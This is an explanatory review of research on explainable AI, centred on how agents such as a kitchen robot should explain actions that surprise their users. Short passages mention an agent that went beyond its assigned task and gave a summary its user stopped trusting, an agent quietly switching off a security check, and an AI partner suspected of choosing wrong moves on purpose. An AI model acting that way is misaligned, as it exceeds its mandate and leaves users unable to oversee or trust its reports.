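# Explanation dialogues when an AI agent does not act as its user expects

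## What is a mismatch between what an agent does and what its user expects?

In computer science, an agent is a robot or program that chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf. A *mismatch* occurs when the agent does something the user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. People then want a reason, and researchers have built systems that try to give one, some through a conversation in which the user can ask questions and object. This work belongs to explainable artificial intelligence. It tries to explain why an agent took a particular action at a particular moment, whereas the best-known work in the field tries to explain why a trained classifier put an image or a loan application into one category.

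*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a user and a robot in a kitchen. There are used cups on the table, and the user tells the robot to put them in the dishwasher. Since the table is nearer, the user expects the robot to start there. Instead, it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door, because the dishwasher is shut and the robot cannot open it while holding things.

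The robot is working correctly, and the cups will get washed. But the user cannot yet tell whether the detour is sensible or a fault, because their *mental model* (what they believe about the agent, the task and the situation) does not predict it. The user may think that the door is open, or that the robot can open it with a cup in its gripper. In either case there is a *knowledge gap*, a fact or rule that one side uses and the other lacks or rejects.

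The robot cannot directly observe the user's mental model. At best it has a *user model*, its own representation of what the user believes. This may be wrong, so an explanation can fit the user model and still fail to address what the user actually believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses separate mathematical symbols for the two models because they can differ.

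A user can expect something without consciously predicting it. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989), a review of advice-giving software, borrowed a distinction between three kinds of "expectation failure". In the first, the user actively predicted something that didn't happen, such as the robot going to the table. In the second, the user took it for granted without thinking about it. In the third, the user expected nothing in particular but, looking back, can't make sense of what happened. Gilbert thought the third kind was the usual one with advice programs, because people consult them to learn something new. Firm predictions are more likely with a kitchen robot, because its user has done the same chores many times.

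A puzzled user will probably ask, "Why are you going to the dishwasher?" This is a *contrastive question*, which has the form "why this instead of that?" Researchers call the "that" the foil, and here the user leaves it unsaid. If the foil is "instead of going to the table first", a good answer mentions the shut door. If it is "instead of putting the cups in the sink", the door is irrelevant, and the good answer is that the user asked for the dishwasher. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell an old joke in which someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies that that is where the money is. He answers "why banks rather than other things?" when the question was presumably "why rob at all?"

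Krarup and colleagues also checked how common such questions are by showing 15 people plans from an automated planner in three scenarios and collecting 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers classed 89.9 per cent of the total as contrastive questions about a particular decision in the plan. That figure deserves some caution because the participants already knew the planner's model well, and because the largest class, with 75 questions, has the form "why is action A used, rather than not being used?" Almost any why-question can be given a "rather than not" ending. The other contrastive classes, with 76 questions in total, name or imply a more definite alternative, such as a different action or time.

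### The robot's side of the disagreement

The kitchen robot is a *BDI agent*, meaning that its programmer has given it explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are statements in memory that the program treats as true, such as that the cups are on the table and the dishwasher door is closed. Its desires are goals, in this case to have the used cups in the dishwasher. Its intentions are the plans it has adopted from a library. Each plan in the library has a triggering event, a condition that the beliefs must satisfy, and a list of steps, which may themselves trigger smaller plans. When the user makes a request, the program adopts a plan whose event matches the request and whose condition holds. The plan for storing a used cup includes a smaller plan for opening the dishwasher if needed. Since the robot believes the door is closed, the smaller plan applies, and the robot drives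 to the dishwasher.

Much of the research on explanation dialogues uses agents of this kind because their inner workings already resemble everyday reasons, such as "it thought the door was shut" or "it wanted the cups inside". This advantage depends on someone having written the plans down. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, warn that plans generated by a language model lack a stable symbolic structure, which may make it harder to trace an action back to its reasons.

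### Four sources of mismatch

The simplest source of a mismatch is that the agent and the user know different facts. For example, a robot may detect that someone closed the dishwasher while the user was out of the room and unaware of it. The robot can then explain its behavior in one sentence, by telling the user that the door is closed.

The two sides may instead agree on every fact but differ in their rules or plans. For example, the user may see that the door is shut but expect the robot to nudge it open with a loaded gripper, as a person would with an elbow. Telling this user that the door is shut does not help, because the user lacks the rule that the robot cannot open the door while its gripper is full.

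Differing priorities are a third source of mismatch, and a more awkward one, because neither side need be mistaken. Suppose the robot could also carry the cups to the counter, open the door and then load them. The user would like that because guests are coming and the table should be clear, but the robot's program ranks fewer trips above a clear table. Krarup and colleagues cite the planning researcher David Smith's argument that questions about plans in mission planning often come from differences in preference between users and planner. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, likewise say that two views of an agent can differ in the order of preference among plans, as well as in the plans themselves, the initial beliefs and the sensor input.

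Finally, the agent may be wrong. A faulty sensor may report that an open door is closed, or the programmer may have written the rule about full hands for an older gripper. This kind of mismatch can be hard to distinguish from the others in conversation. A robot with a bad sensor and a user who has not looked at the door produce the same disagreement, and the only way to tell which is wrong is to check the door. When the agent itself takes part in the dialogue, Dennis and Oren assume that its record of events is correct, so any disagreement reveals a mistake in the other party's assumptions. This makes proofs easier, but it is risky in a real kitchen, where the robot's record may be wrong.

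A user's surprise at what an agent does doesn't show which of them is right. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move. Onlookers are astonished because their model of the toddler was inaccurate.

A user can also be puzzled without lacking any knowledge. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) trace the need for explanation to differences between the models and to people's limited ability to work out what follows from a model. A user may know that the door is shut and that the robot needs free hands, but not have connected the two facts. Connecting two facts takes a second, but working through a plan of two hundred steps may be more than anyone can do. The user then needs help with the reasoning rather than a new fact.

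### Why a dialogue and not a printout

A BDI agent can keep an *execution trace*, a time-ordered record of its perceptions, beliefs, selected plans and actions. The reason for the detour is somewhere in that record, so one way to explain the detour would be to print the trace for the user to read.

Programmers tried something close to this with expert systems, programs that reached conclusions by chaining rules taken from human specialists. From the medical system MYCIN in 1976 onwards, users could ask such programs "How?" and "Why?". The program answered "How?" with its proof trace, the record of deductions behind a conclusion. Users could ask "Why?" when the program had asked them a question, and it would list the stack of goals it was still trying to resolve. Both answers were by-products of the inference, so they took almost no extra computation.

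Gilbert's review lists several problems with explanations based on rule traces. Their order came from the layout of the rule base, and people often could not follow it. The explanations were long, and they repeated deductions and reported internal arithmetic. They gave minute detail to users who wanted the broad picture, and took no account of what users already knew. A trace shows rules applied to one case, so to learn from it a reader must already know a good deal about the rules, as an engineer debugging the program does but few other people do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) likewise says that these techniques helped expert users with debugging but did little to provide the explanations people want in everyday life.

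Another defect of proof traces, which matters especially for mismatches, is that they record the rules that fired but not what did not happen. The kitchen user wants to know why the robot did *not* go to the table, and a list of what the robot did doesn't include the reason. Something can fail to occur for endlessly many reasons, nearly all irrelevant, so the system needs some idea of what the user had in mind before it can choose which to give.

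An early fix was to shorten the trace. A 1980 system called BLAH kept a separate "user's view" of its knowledge and cut from each explanation whatever the user was assumed to know already. Gilbert doubted that programs would soon be able to find out what a user knows. Sorting users into types such as naive and expert was too coarse, and more ambitious models assumed that people have stable goals and plans, which Gilbert thought incorrect most of the time. A *single-shot explanation*, given once with no chance for the user to reply, also has to be right the first time.

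In an *explanation dialogue* both sides can ask, assert and object until they find or understand the disagreement, so the user model does not have to be correct. Gilbert gives an abstract example of this, which can be adapted to the kitchen. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the user knows the door is shut, and explains only that it needs free hands to open it. The user knew that opening the door takes free hands but had not noticed that it was shut. The user can guess from the odd emphasis what the robot took for granted and reply, "Oh, is the door shut?" The robot can then tell where its user model was wrong. If the user cannot guess and just asks "why?", the robot learns that something in its user model needs correcting, but not which part. Gilbert suggests that a speaker can do without an elaborate model of the hearer by presuming that the hearer knows everything necessary and letting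 them ask when they do not.

Dennis and Oren make much the same case for BDI agents. When people explain things to each other, they skip what they think the listener already knows, and the listener's questions direct them to the part in dispute. Reading through nested plans, by contrast, may take about as much effort as debugging any other program. Researchers have also tried to make the trace itself easier to understand. In 2019 Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted methods for debugging agent programs to answer why-questions from the end users of robots. The idea was to give users a "why did you do that?" button.

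Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, agree that a raw trace may satisfy a developer but not an end user. They object, however, that in a dialogue like Dennis and Oren's the user may have to ask a long chain of "why?" questions before reaching the fact that matters. They would rather have the user name the foil (what they expected instead) at the start and let the program search the trace. This works well for a user who knows what they expected, but is less helpful to Gilbert's third kind of user, who is baffled but expected nothing definite.

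A separate line of research studied mismatches as a cause of lost trust. In *Probabilistic Human-Computer Trust Handling*, Nothdurft, Richter and Minker (2014) attributed losses of trust to "incongruent models of the system", meaning that the system acts differently from how the user has come to think it works. They tested this with a website on which people organised four parties, ordering food and drinks. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the next two, the system changed people's orders without warning because guests had cancelled, which the users did not know. Some participants got no explanation, some got the reason for the change, and some also learned how the system had found out. Of the 98 people who reached the changes, 59 finished. In the group without explanations, 47 per cent quit during those rounds, against 33 and 35 per cent in the other two groups. Ratings of how understandable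 the system was fell by 1.2 points on a five-point scale in the group without explanations, and by 0.5 and 0.4 in the other two.

The final ratings come only from people who stayed, and more people had left the group that received no explanations, so the true gap may well be larger. The explanations were single lines of text at the bottom of a web page. The study is evidence that giving an explanation after a mismatch is better than giving none, but it did not test whether letting users reply adds anything.

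### Whether to explain, what to say, and who should change their mind

A system that reacts to mismatches needs a *trigger*, an event or test that makes it start an explanation. The most obvious trigger is a question from the user. The robot could also explain itself unasked if, based on its user model, it expects the detour to look strange. But a robot that comments on everything soon becomes a nuisance. Wang and colleagues treat when to explain as a separate problem from what to say, and surveyed people on both. When an explanation is needed also changes over time. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people ask for fewer reasons as they come to trust someone and understand that person better.

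Once the robot has decided to speak, it could truthfully say that it is going to the dishwasher to store the cups, say that it believes the door is shut, or share one of its many other beliefs about the kitchen. Which of these helps depends on the mismatch between what the robot does and what the user expects. One well-studied method, *model reconciliation*, looks for a change to the user's model under which the robot's plan would make sense.

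Both of these choices assume that the user will change their mind, which need not happen. Krarup and colleagues note that when two models give different results, one or both must change, and that a user may end the exchange convinced that their own plan was better all along. Gilbert observed that when each party "knows" the opposite of what the other knows, someone must unlearn something, and admitted that little was understood about how this happens. The agent can also do what the user expects without changing its beliefs, by taking the route the user expects even if it requires an extra trip.

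Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people can be satisfied with a misleading explanation if it matches what they want to hear. They also ask that explanations be sound, meaning that the stated reason is the real one and the decision would change without it. In the kitchen, the user can test this by opening the door beforehand next time. If the shut door is really why the robot went to the dishwasher first, it should now go straight to the table.

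## Does surprise make people want an explanation?

Using surprise as a trigger makes sense only if surprised people want explanations more than unsurprised people do. Wang and colleagues tested this for the kitchen robot with an online survey of 33 volunteers from several academic institutions, most aged 25 to 34. Each participant saw a still picture of the kitchen and the robot, then read short descriptions of household tasks in which the robot did something people would probably not expect. Everyone answered at least three of the six scenarios, which gave 120 responses. For each scenario, people rated their surprise from 1 ("not at all surprised") to 5 ("extremely surprised") and said whether they would like the robot to explain its action.

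The more surprised people felt, the more often they said they wanted an explanation. In a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The odds are the number of people who say yes for every one who says no.

### From odds to probabilities

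Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people were more than three times as likely to want one, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio. The published regression starts from odds of 0.22, so the odds at a surprise rating of 1 are 0.22 × 3.30, or 0.73. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.73 / 1.73, or 42 per cent.

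| Surprise rating | Odds of wanting an explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 4 | 26 | 96% |
| 5 | 86 | 99% |

Between ratings 1 and 2, the odds of wanting an explanation more than triple, but the probability rises only from 42 to 71 per cent, a factor of about 1.7. Between 4 and 5, the probability hardly changes. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. For example, if 2 per cent of people had wanted an explanation to begin with, an odds ratio of 3.30 would have raised that to about 6 per cent.

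The probabilities in the table are based on ratings coded from 1 to 5 in the regression. If the researchers coded them from 0 to 4, every probability moves down a row, and only 18 per cent of the least surprised people wanted an explanation. The starting odds are also uncertain, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.70. On either coding, a clear majority of moderately surprised people wanted the robot to explain, so a robot that explained itself only to astonished users would disappoint many of them.

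### Thirty-three people, 120 answers

The regression, as reported, treats the 120 responses as independent, although they came from 33 people. Someone who wants reasons for everything will say yes to every scenario, so their fourth answer adds little information to the first three. Such differences between people can be large. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) had 100 people rate, on a five-point scale, how important it was that a household robot could answer various questions. The standard deviation was 0.58 between people's baselines and 0.26 between scenarios. The researchers accounted for this with a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant and each scenario its own baseline. The same method would suit the kitchen data.

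Ignoring repeated answers from the same person usually makes a confidence interval too narrow. The size of the error depends on how consistent each person is, both in feeling surprised and in wanting explanations. If two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.5 on both counts, a standard approximation would widen the interval to roughly 1.7 to 6.6. In the worst case, each person repeats the same pair of answers every time, so the survey holds only 33 independent observations and the interval runs from about 1.2 to 9.1. Even that interval stays above 1, the value that would mean no link. The link is therefore probably real, but its strength is less certain than the published interval suggests.

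The choice of scenarios is a bigger limitation. All six contained an action meant to be unexpected, so the 42 per cent at the bottom of the scale were responding to something written to surprise them, and we can't infer from that figure how many people would want an explanation of a routine action. People also rated their surprise and their wish for an explanation in the same questionnaire, and something else, such as a suspicion that the robot was broken, could have raised both. Nor did they have to stop and listen to the explanation they said they wanted, as they would in a real kitchen.

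*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) does include ordinary behavior. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot was unable to do, and said whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot acted normally and succeeded. Participants thought apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. The study compared types of situation rather than degrees of surprise, but it supports the idea that people care about reasons mainly when something unusual has happened.

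### What the kitchen users wanted to hear

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how useful six kinds of explanation were for each unexpected action. The examples in the table are illustrations based on the dishwasher story.

| Content | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | The dishwasher is shut, and I can't open it while holding things | 4.38 |
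| The same, plus a redundant action | ... and afterwards I will drive to the table | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | The door is shut, the cups are on the table, the counter is clear ... | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | I intend to open the door, fetch the cups, load them ... | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | I am putting away the cups | 1.59 |
| The bare action | I am going to the dishwasher | 1.53 |

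The two lowest-rated kinds of explanation repeat what users already know, since they can see where the robot is going and they gave the order. Someone who walked in later and had not heard the order might find the goal much more useful. The other ratings suggest that leaving out the important fact is far worse than including it among unnecessary details. Adding a redundant action to the key factors lowered the rating by about 0.3 points, and a long list of beliefs scored 0.5 points lower than the key factors alone. Reporting only the action lowered the rating by almost three points.

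Participants rated how useful the explanations looked, but the survey did not check whether they understood the robot better afterwards. Participants could also judge only the kinds of explanation that the researchers had written. That matters because older experiments with a different sort of system gave less clear results.

Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, showed 181 people the output of a text classifier, along with explanations of how it had sorted texts into categories. Factual explanations gave the reason for the chosen category, while counterfactual ones gave the reason for choosing that category instead of another. Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit output people expected, and that counterfactual ones would suit output they did not expect. Factual explanations did suit expected output, but neither kind seemed appropriate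 for unexpected output, although the counterfactual ones had some of the necessary elements. So information about what a user expected can help a system identify when a factual explanation will do, but it doesn't settle what the system should say after a mismatch.

In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people which explanation they would want. Most wanted none when the output matched their expectations. When it did not, their preferences varied, and the results depended on how the researchers asked. People choosing from a list agreed with each other less than those writing in their own words, who leaned slightly towards an account of the program's internal workings. Wang and colleagues' list did not include an account of this kind.

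One possible reason the contrastive explanation failed for the classifier, while a plain fact about a door worked well for the robot, is that the robot's detour was sensible and the shut door makes this obvious. A classifier that puts a text in a surprising category may simply be wrong. Hearing why it preferred that category to another won't make the choice look right, and the user may wonder what went wrong inside the classifier.

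Later studies have examined related questions rather than repeating the experiments. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared causal explanations in smart environments, where fixed rules control the devices, with counterfactual ones that tell users what they could have done differently to get the result they wanted. The 17 participants preferred causal explanations when time was short, partly because the wording was simpler, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to solve a problem. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that the explanation people want depends partly on what they plan to do next.

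### The same behavior surprises some users and not others

Another older study shows how hard it is to say in advance what will surprise people. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, asked 63 people what they expected from a chatbot before giving them one that answered questions about business travel. Some expected to type keywords and others full sentences. Some expected a direct answer, and others a long series of questions first. No expectation was common to everyone, and even the popular ones had a sizable minority against them. (The researchers counted a rating of 3 out of 5 as holding an expectation, so some of these may have been lukewarm.)

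Each participant then used one of three systems. The first went through its whole tree of questions, the second answered immediately, and the third adapted to how the user phrased the request. People reached their goal in 29 of 66 dialogues with the first, 35 of 61 with the second and 47 of 61 with the third. The study measured success, trust and usability rather than surprise or the wish for an explanation, so it can't confirm the kitchen result. It does show that users can differ in whether they expect a long series of questions.

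The same difficulty arises with more recent agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes first-time users who thought they had to give the agent a task one step at a time. They typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. These users would benefit less from an explanation of that result than from learning how much of a task to give the agent at once.

### Questions without surprise

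People also ask for explanations to check, learn or fix something. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, showed 372 people a video of a robot that failed to hand over a cup when asked. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the viewers did not know this. When asked why the robot should explain, 26 per cent said that it had not done what they expected, and 22 per cent wanted to confirm that it would do the task, could do it or would do it correctly. About 14 per cent wanted to understand the robot better, and 12 per cent wanted to help it or get it fixed. Each person could give several reasons.

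Unmet expectations were the most common reason, but about three-quarters of the participants didn't mention them. That may understate the role of surprise, because everyone had just watched a robot fail, and some may have felt surprised but written down what they would use the explanation for. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) draws a similar distinction. After a failure, people wanted an explanation so that they could fix or reprogram the robot, but after unexpected behavior that wasn't a failure, they wanted to understand how it saw the world.

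When people aren't given a reason, they may supply one themselves. In some of Han and Yanco's videos, the robot shook its head to signal that it could not reach the cup, and viewers took this for disobedience. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a participant solving problems with an AI partner suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose.

People still have questions when nothing goes wrong, but most aren't about reasons. Wachowiak and colleagues showed participants videos and written reports of robots doing mostly routine household tasks, and collected 1,893 questions. About a tenth were why-questions. Far more were about details of what the robot had done or what else it could do. Some people wanted to check on the robot ("Did you check the smoke alarm was functional before you started cooking?"), and others were just curious ("Was the cat afraid of you?"). Why-questions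 had the second-lowest importance rating of the 12 categories, at 3.58 out of 5, while questions about how the robot would handle possible problems had the highest, at 4.01. The study required everyone to write questions, so it can't show how often people would ask unprompted. The results still fit the idea that surprise leads people to ask "why?" in particular, and that answering only why-questions would leave out much of what users want to know.

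*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein to the motives for seeking explanations. On this theory, people seek information because they think it will help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. Surprise is most obviously connected to the desire to understand. The same motives can also make people avoid information, as when someone who expects bad news avoids hearing the reason. The paper offers no new data, but its argument suggests that even a very surprised user may not want an explanation.

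### Surprise without questions

Some surprises are welcome. If the robot loads the cups and then wipes the table without being told to, the user might rate this 5 out of 5 for surprise and feel no need to question it. *Expectancy violations theory*, from communication research, separates whether behavior breaks an expectation from whether the person likes it. This gives four cases: positive violations (pleasant surprises), negative violations (unpleasant surprises), positive confirmations (good things the person expected) and negative confirmations (bad things the person expected). The kitchen survey's surprise scale doesn't distinguish pleasant surprises from unpleasant ones. It also can't identify negative confirmations, such as a robot dropping a cup just as its user feared. That user isn't surprised, but may well want to know why it happened.

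Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, applied the theory to 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with the chatbot. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when the system admits a failure and corrects it. Another possibility is that chatbots mostly apologize after a complaint, and the students who complain are already the keenest users. If the researchers are right, people may want the system to fix the problem after an unpleasant surprise more than they want an explanation.

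Experienced users of AI agents often fix problems themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gave 73 such users descriptions of agents behaving unexpectedly and asked how they would respond. Among participants who had experienced the problem described, 36 per cent of the longer-term remedies were changes to the agent's instructions. Other remedies included restricting its permissions and checking its work by hand. The survey asked for remedies, so participants may also have wanted explanations. But one participant, whose agent had gone beyond the task, reviewed the changes, discarded them all and redid the work. That person now reviews every change instead of trusting the agent's summary, and would presumably be just as wary of its explanations.

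Users also have to notice a mismatch before it can surprise them. Across the 23 kinds of failure in the same study, participants tended to think that the failures they judged more serious were harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). If an agent quietly switches off a security check, its user may never ask why, because they don't know it happened.

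## How can an agent tell that an action will surprise its user?

An agent that explains itself only when asked will not reveal mismatches the user hasn't noticed. It can instead predict surprise by checking each action against its user model before carrying it out. This gives the user time to object, but the prediction is only as accurate as the model. The agent can also detect surprise by watching for questions, objections or signs of confusion. This evidence comes from the actual user, but only after the agent has acted.

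### A list of what the user expects next

Wang and colleagues propose a way for the kitchen robot to predict surprise. For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to come next. If the robot's next action is not in that set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. The sets can start empty, so that the robot explains everything the first time, or a programmer can fill them in advance with actions that follow from the user's order or often occur together, such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can have separate sets, because the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is driving to the kitchen and a housemate may not.

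Suppose the robot clears the cups once on Monday and twice on Tuesday. Here, the user's order counts as the step before the robot's first action. At the start, the user expects the robot to drive to the table first.

| Time | Dishwasher door | Robot's first action | Expected first actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Shut | Drive to dishwasher | Drive to table | Robot explains, then adds the action to the set |
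| Tuesday morning | Shut | Drive to dishwasher | Drive to table or dishwasher | Robot says nothing |
| Tuesday evening | Open, but a faulty sensor reports it shut | Drive to dishwasher | Drive to table or dishwasher | Robot says nothing |

The explanation on Monday is useful, and the silence on Tuesday morning is fine if the user listened and remembers. But on Tuesday evening, the silence keeps the user from noticing a fault. If the robot had said again that the door was shut, the user could have looked and corrected the robot.

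The method assumes that one explanation teaches the user permanently. The user may have been on the phone on Monday, or may have forgotten the rule a month later, but the algorithm never removes an action from a set. Over a year in the same kitchen, the robot will explain less and less, regardless of what its user understands. Storing the reason with each pair of actions would help when the robot makes a familiar detour for a new reason, but not on Tuesday evening, when the robot acts for the same reason as on Monday even though that reason is now false.

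The pseudocode also has some smaller problems. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks every action and adds those it will explain to the set, but it gives each explanation only just before the action. If the robot drops the plan in between, it will treat the user as familiar with an action they have neither seen nor heard about. The loop also compares only neighbouring actions within one plan, so it never tests the first. If driving to the dishwasher is the first step of the smaller plan for opening the door, the loop misses the detour that motivated the method. In a diagram in the same paper, the robot compares each action with the one it performed last, which would catch the detour. Finally, a robot that stops halfway has no next action to test, so the method cannot detect when something the user expected does not happen.

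Wang and colleagues built a simulated household robot in Jason, a programming platform for BDI agents. The robot looks up each upcoming event in a predefined list of expected behaviors. The prototype shows that a BDI program can include such a check. Users took part only in the earlier survey and did not test the algorithm, so it is still unknown whether it picks out the actions that surprise people.

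### Expectations that most people share

An agent can also predict surprise without tracking what each user has seen. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that agents working in teams with people should explain surprising actions in advance. They got the idea from watching their own agents suddenly change course. They would assume the agent was broken, then find that it had a good reason. An early explanation also lets the user change the plan. If a firefighting drone announces that it is diverting to a fast-growing fire, its supervisor can keep it on its original target and send another drone instead.

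Gervasio and colleagues use "expectation norms", common-sense assumptions about what any teammate would expect, instead of a detailed user model. They list seven norms, with examples mostly involving drones.

| The user expects the agent to... | The agent can look for... | Example of a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Act as it has in similar situations | A departure from its past behavior | Abandoning a rescue because of an engine fire |
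| Operate normally | Rare conditions behind the action | Fighting a type of fire it normally leaves alone, because it blocks an urgent evacuation |
| Know what the user knows | A decision based on information the user lacks | Suggesting an odd driving route because of traffic |
| Respect stated preferences | A preference that the plan violates | Entering a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds |
| Choose the obvious option | Another option with much the same result | Putting out two fires in an unexpected order |
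| Stick to its plan | A marked change of direction or target | Diverting to a newly detected group |
| Head towards its goal | A gap between its apparent and real destination | Fetching equipment from a depot first |

The kitchen detour violates the last of these norms and probably the one about shared knowledge. But most of the norms don't account for what the user has already learned. A robot that followed them would announce the shut door every day, whereas Wang and colleagues' robot falls silent too soon. The norms also rest on the assumption that the user and the agent want the same things.

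Gervasio and colleagues tested advance explanations on four people, who had to work out what a team of drones was doing from snapshots of a changing scene. All four found the explanations useful, but a test this small can't show which of the seven norms predict surprise. The researchers were also experimenting with a graded measure, in which an agent is more likely to explain an assignment the further that assignment falls short of the best one available. A similar measure compares a plan's cost in the agent's model with its cost in the user's model.

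### Keeping track of whether an explanation worked

A better user model would allow for explanations that fail. *Probabilistic Explanation Dialog Augmentation*, by Nothdurft, Richter and Minker, describes a system that never assumes the user has understood. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's trust, which has five components, including how understandable and how reliable the system seems. The system keeps a probability for each component and updates it after every step, using evidence such as how long the user spent on a screen and what they clicked.

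For example, if the system has just explained how it works and the user clicks "OK" after about their usual viewing time, the model assigns a high probability to their having understood. A click after half a second could be much weaker evidence. Every step, including an explanation, carries a penalty, and the program searches for the sequence that best preserves trust with the smallest total penalty. Meanwhile, an ordinary script runs the task. When the program's recommended next step differs from the script's, the system pauses the script, gives the explanation and then resumes it.

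This would address the main weakness of the expected-successor sets, because an explanation makes the user more likely to understand but doesn't guarantee it. The probabilities are hard to get right, however. The designers wrote them as if-then rules. Their study of party planning showed that explanations help after unexpected changes, but they had not yet tested whether this system gives explanations at the right moments.

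### Questions and signs of confusion

Once the agent has acted, the clearest sign of a mismatch is a question from the user. *When to explain* (Krause and Vossen, 2020) lists questions, commands and urgency as direct triggers for an explanation. An example of urgency is a robot in an older person's home seeing a danger that the person has overlooked. The indirect triggers are confusion, uncertainty on the agent's part, conflicting beliefs, a lack of trust and a conflict of interest, in which the two sides understand each other but disagree about the plan or method.

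Only some of these triggers require the robot to watch its user. It may detect before it acts that its reading of the scene is uncertain, and it may find a conflict of beliefs by checking its user model. To detect confusion, it has to observe the person. Krause and Vossen suggest looking for lowered eyebrows with tightened eyelids, head-scratching, a rising tone of voice and hesitations, with "um" signalling more uncertainty than "uh". A robot could use the same cues after an explanation to see whether it had worked. This was a proposal rather than a working system, and some of the evidence for the cues comes from people studying on computers. The cues may also have causes other than the robot, as when a user in a kitchen frowns at a recipe.

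Where people look may help to separate the two. *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) reports that people who need help with a task tend to look up at the robot or glance between the robot and the task. Someone who keeps looking at the task probably doesn't need help. But the paper studied people who were stuck on their own task. A person watching a robot do chores will look at it anyway, so their gaze may be less informative.

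Another drawback of relying on questions is that people often don't ask them. Stange and Kopp (2023), in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, built a robot that explained its behavior on request, but participants were hesitant to ask even though the researchers had told them to. Some who did ask wanted to know about the robot's earlier actions, so the researchers gave it a searchable memory of past events.

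Stange and Kopp also showed 97 people videos of six surprising robot behaviors with explanations. The explanations made every behavior easier to understand except the one that was already the clearest. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviors seem more desirable, but did not make the desirable ones seem significantly more so. A robot that can't explain everything might therefore start by explaining actions that are both surprising and unwelcome.

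### When is an explanation worth the interruption?

An explanation takes some of the user's attention, so an agent should not give one just because it predicts surprise. Let *p* be the chance that the user will be confused without an explanation, *C* the harm from that confusion and *I* the harm from the interruption. If explanations always prevent the confusion, the agent should give one when *p* × *C* is greater than *I*.

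Suppose, using invented numbers, that a confused user loses 60 seconds stopping the robot and checking the dishwasher, while listening to an explanation takes 5 seconds. Explaining is then better than silence if the chance of confusion is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent. The robot could also wait for signs of confusion. If it always notices them after 20 seconds and then explains, each confused user loses 25 seconds and the others lose nothing.

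| Chance of confusion | Explain first | Wait for signs | Never explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 s | 12.5 s | 30 s |
| 5% | 5 s | 1.25 s | 3 s |

With these numbers, the robot should explain first when the chance of confusion is above 20 per cent and otherwise wait. If it fails to notice half of the confused users, that threshold falls to about 12 per cent. So prediction and detection work best together, and the better a robot is at noticing confusion, the less it needs to explain in advance. The expected-successor method in effect sets *p* to 100 per cent before the first explanation and to zero after it.

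Waiting makes much less sense when the user can't undo the action. If the robot is about to throw away leftovers that took half an hour to cook, a 5-second warning is worthwhile even if there is only a 0.3 per cent chance that the user would object. But an interruption can take up far more than 5 seconds of the user's time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. An agent might do better to hold a minor explanation until its user takes a break.

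*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out a similar trade-off for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. The agent pauses so that the user can check its work, rather than to explain it. Frequent pauses waste time, but without them an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and the user then has to search the whole record for it and wait while the agent redoes the later steps. The paper's model takes the probability that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo a step. It then works backwards from the end of the task to calculate which checkpoints minimise the expected total time.

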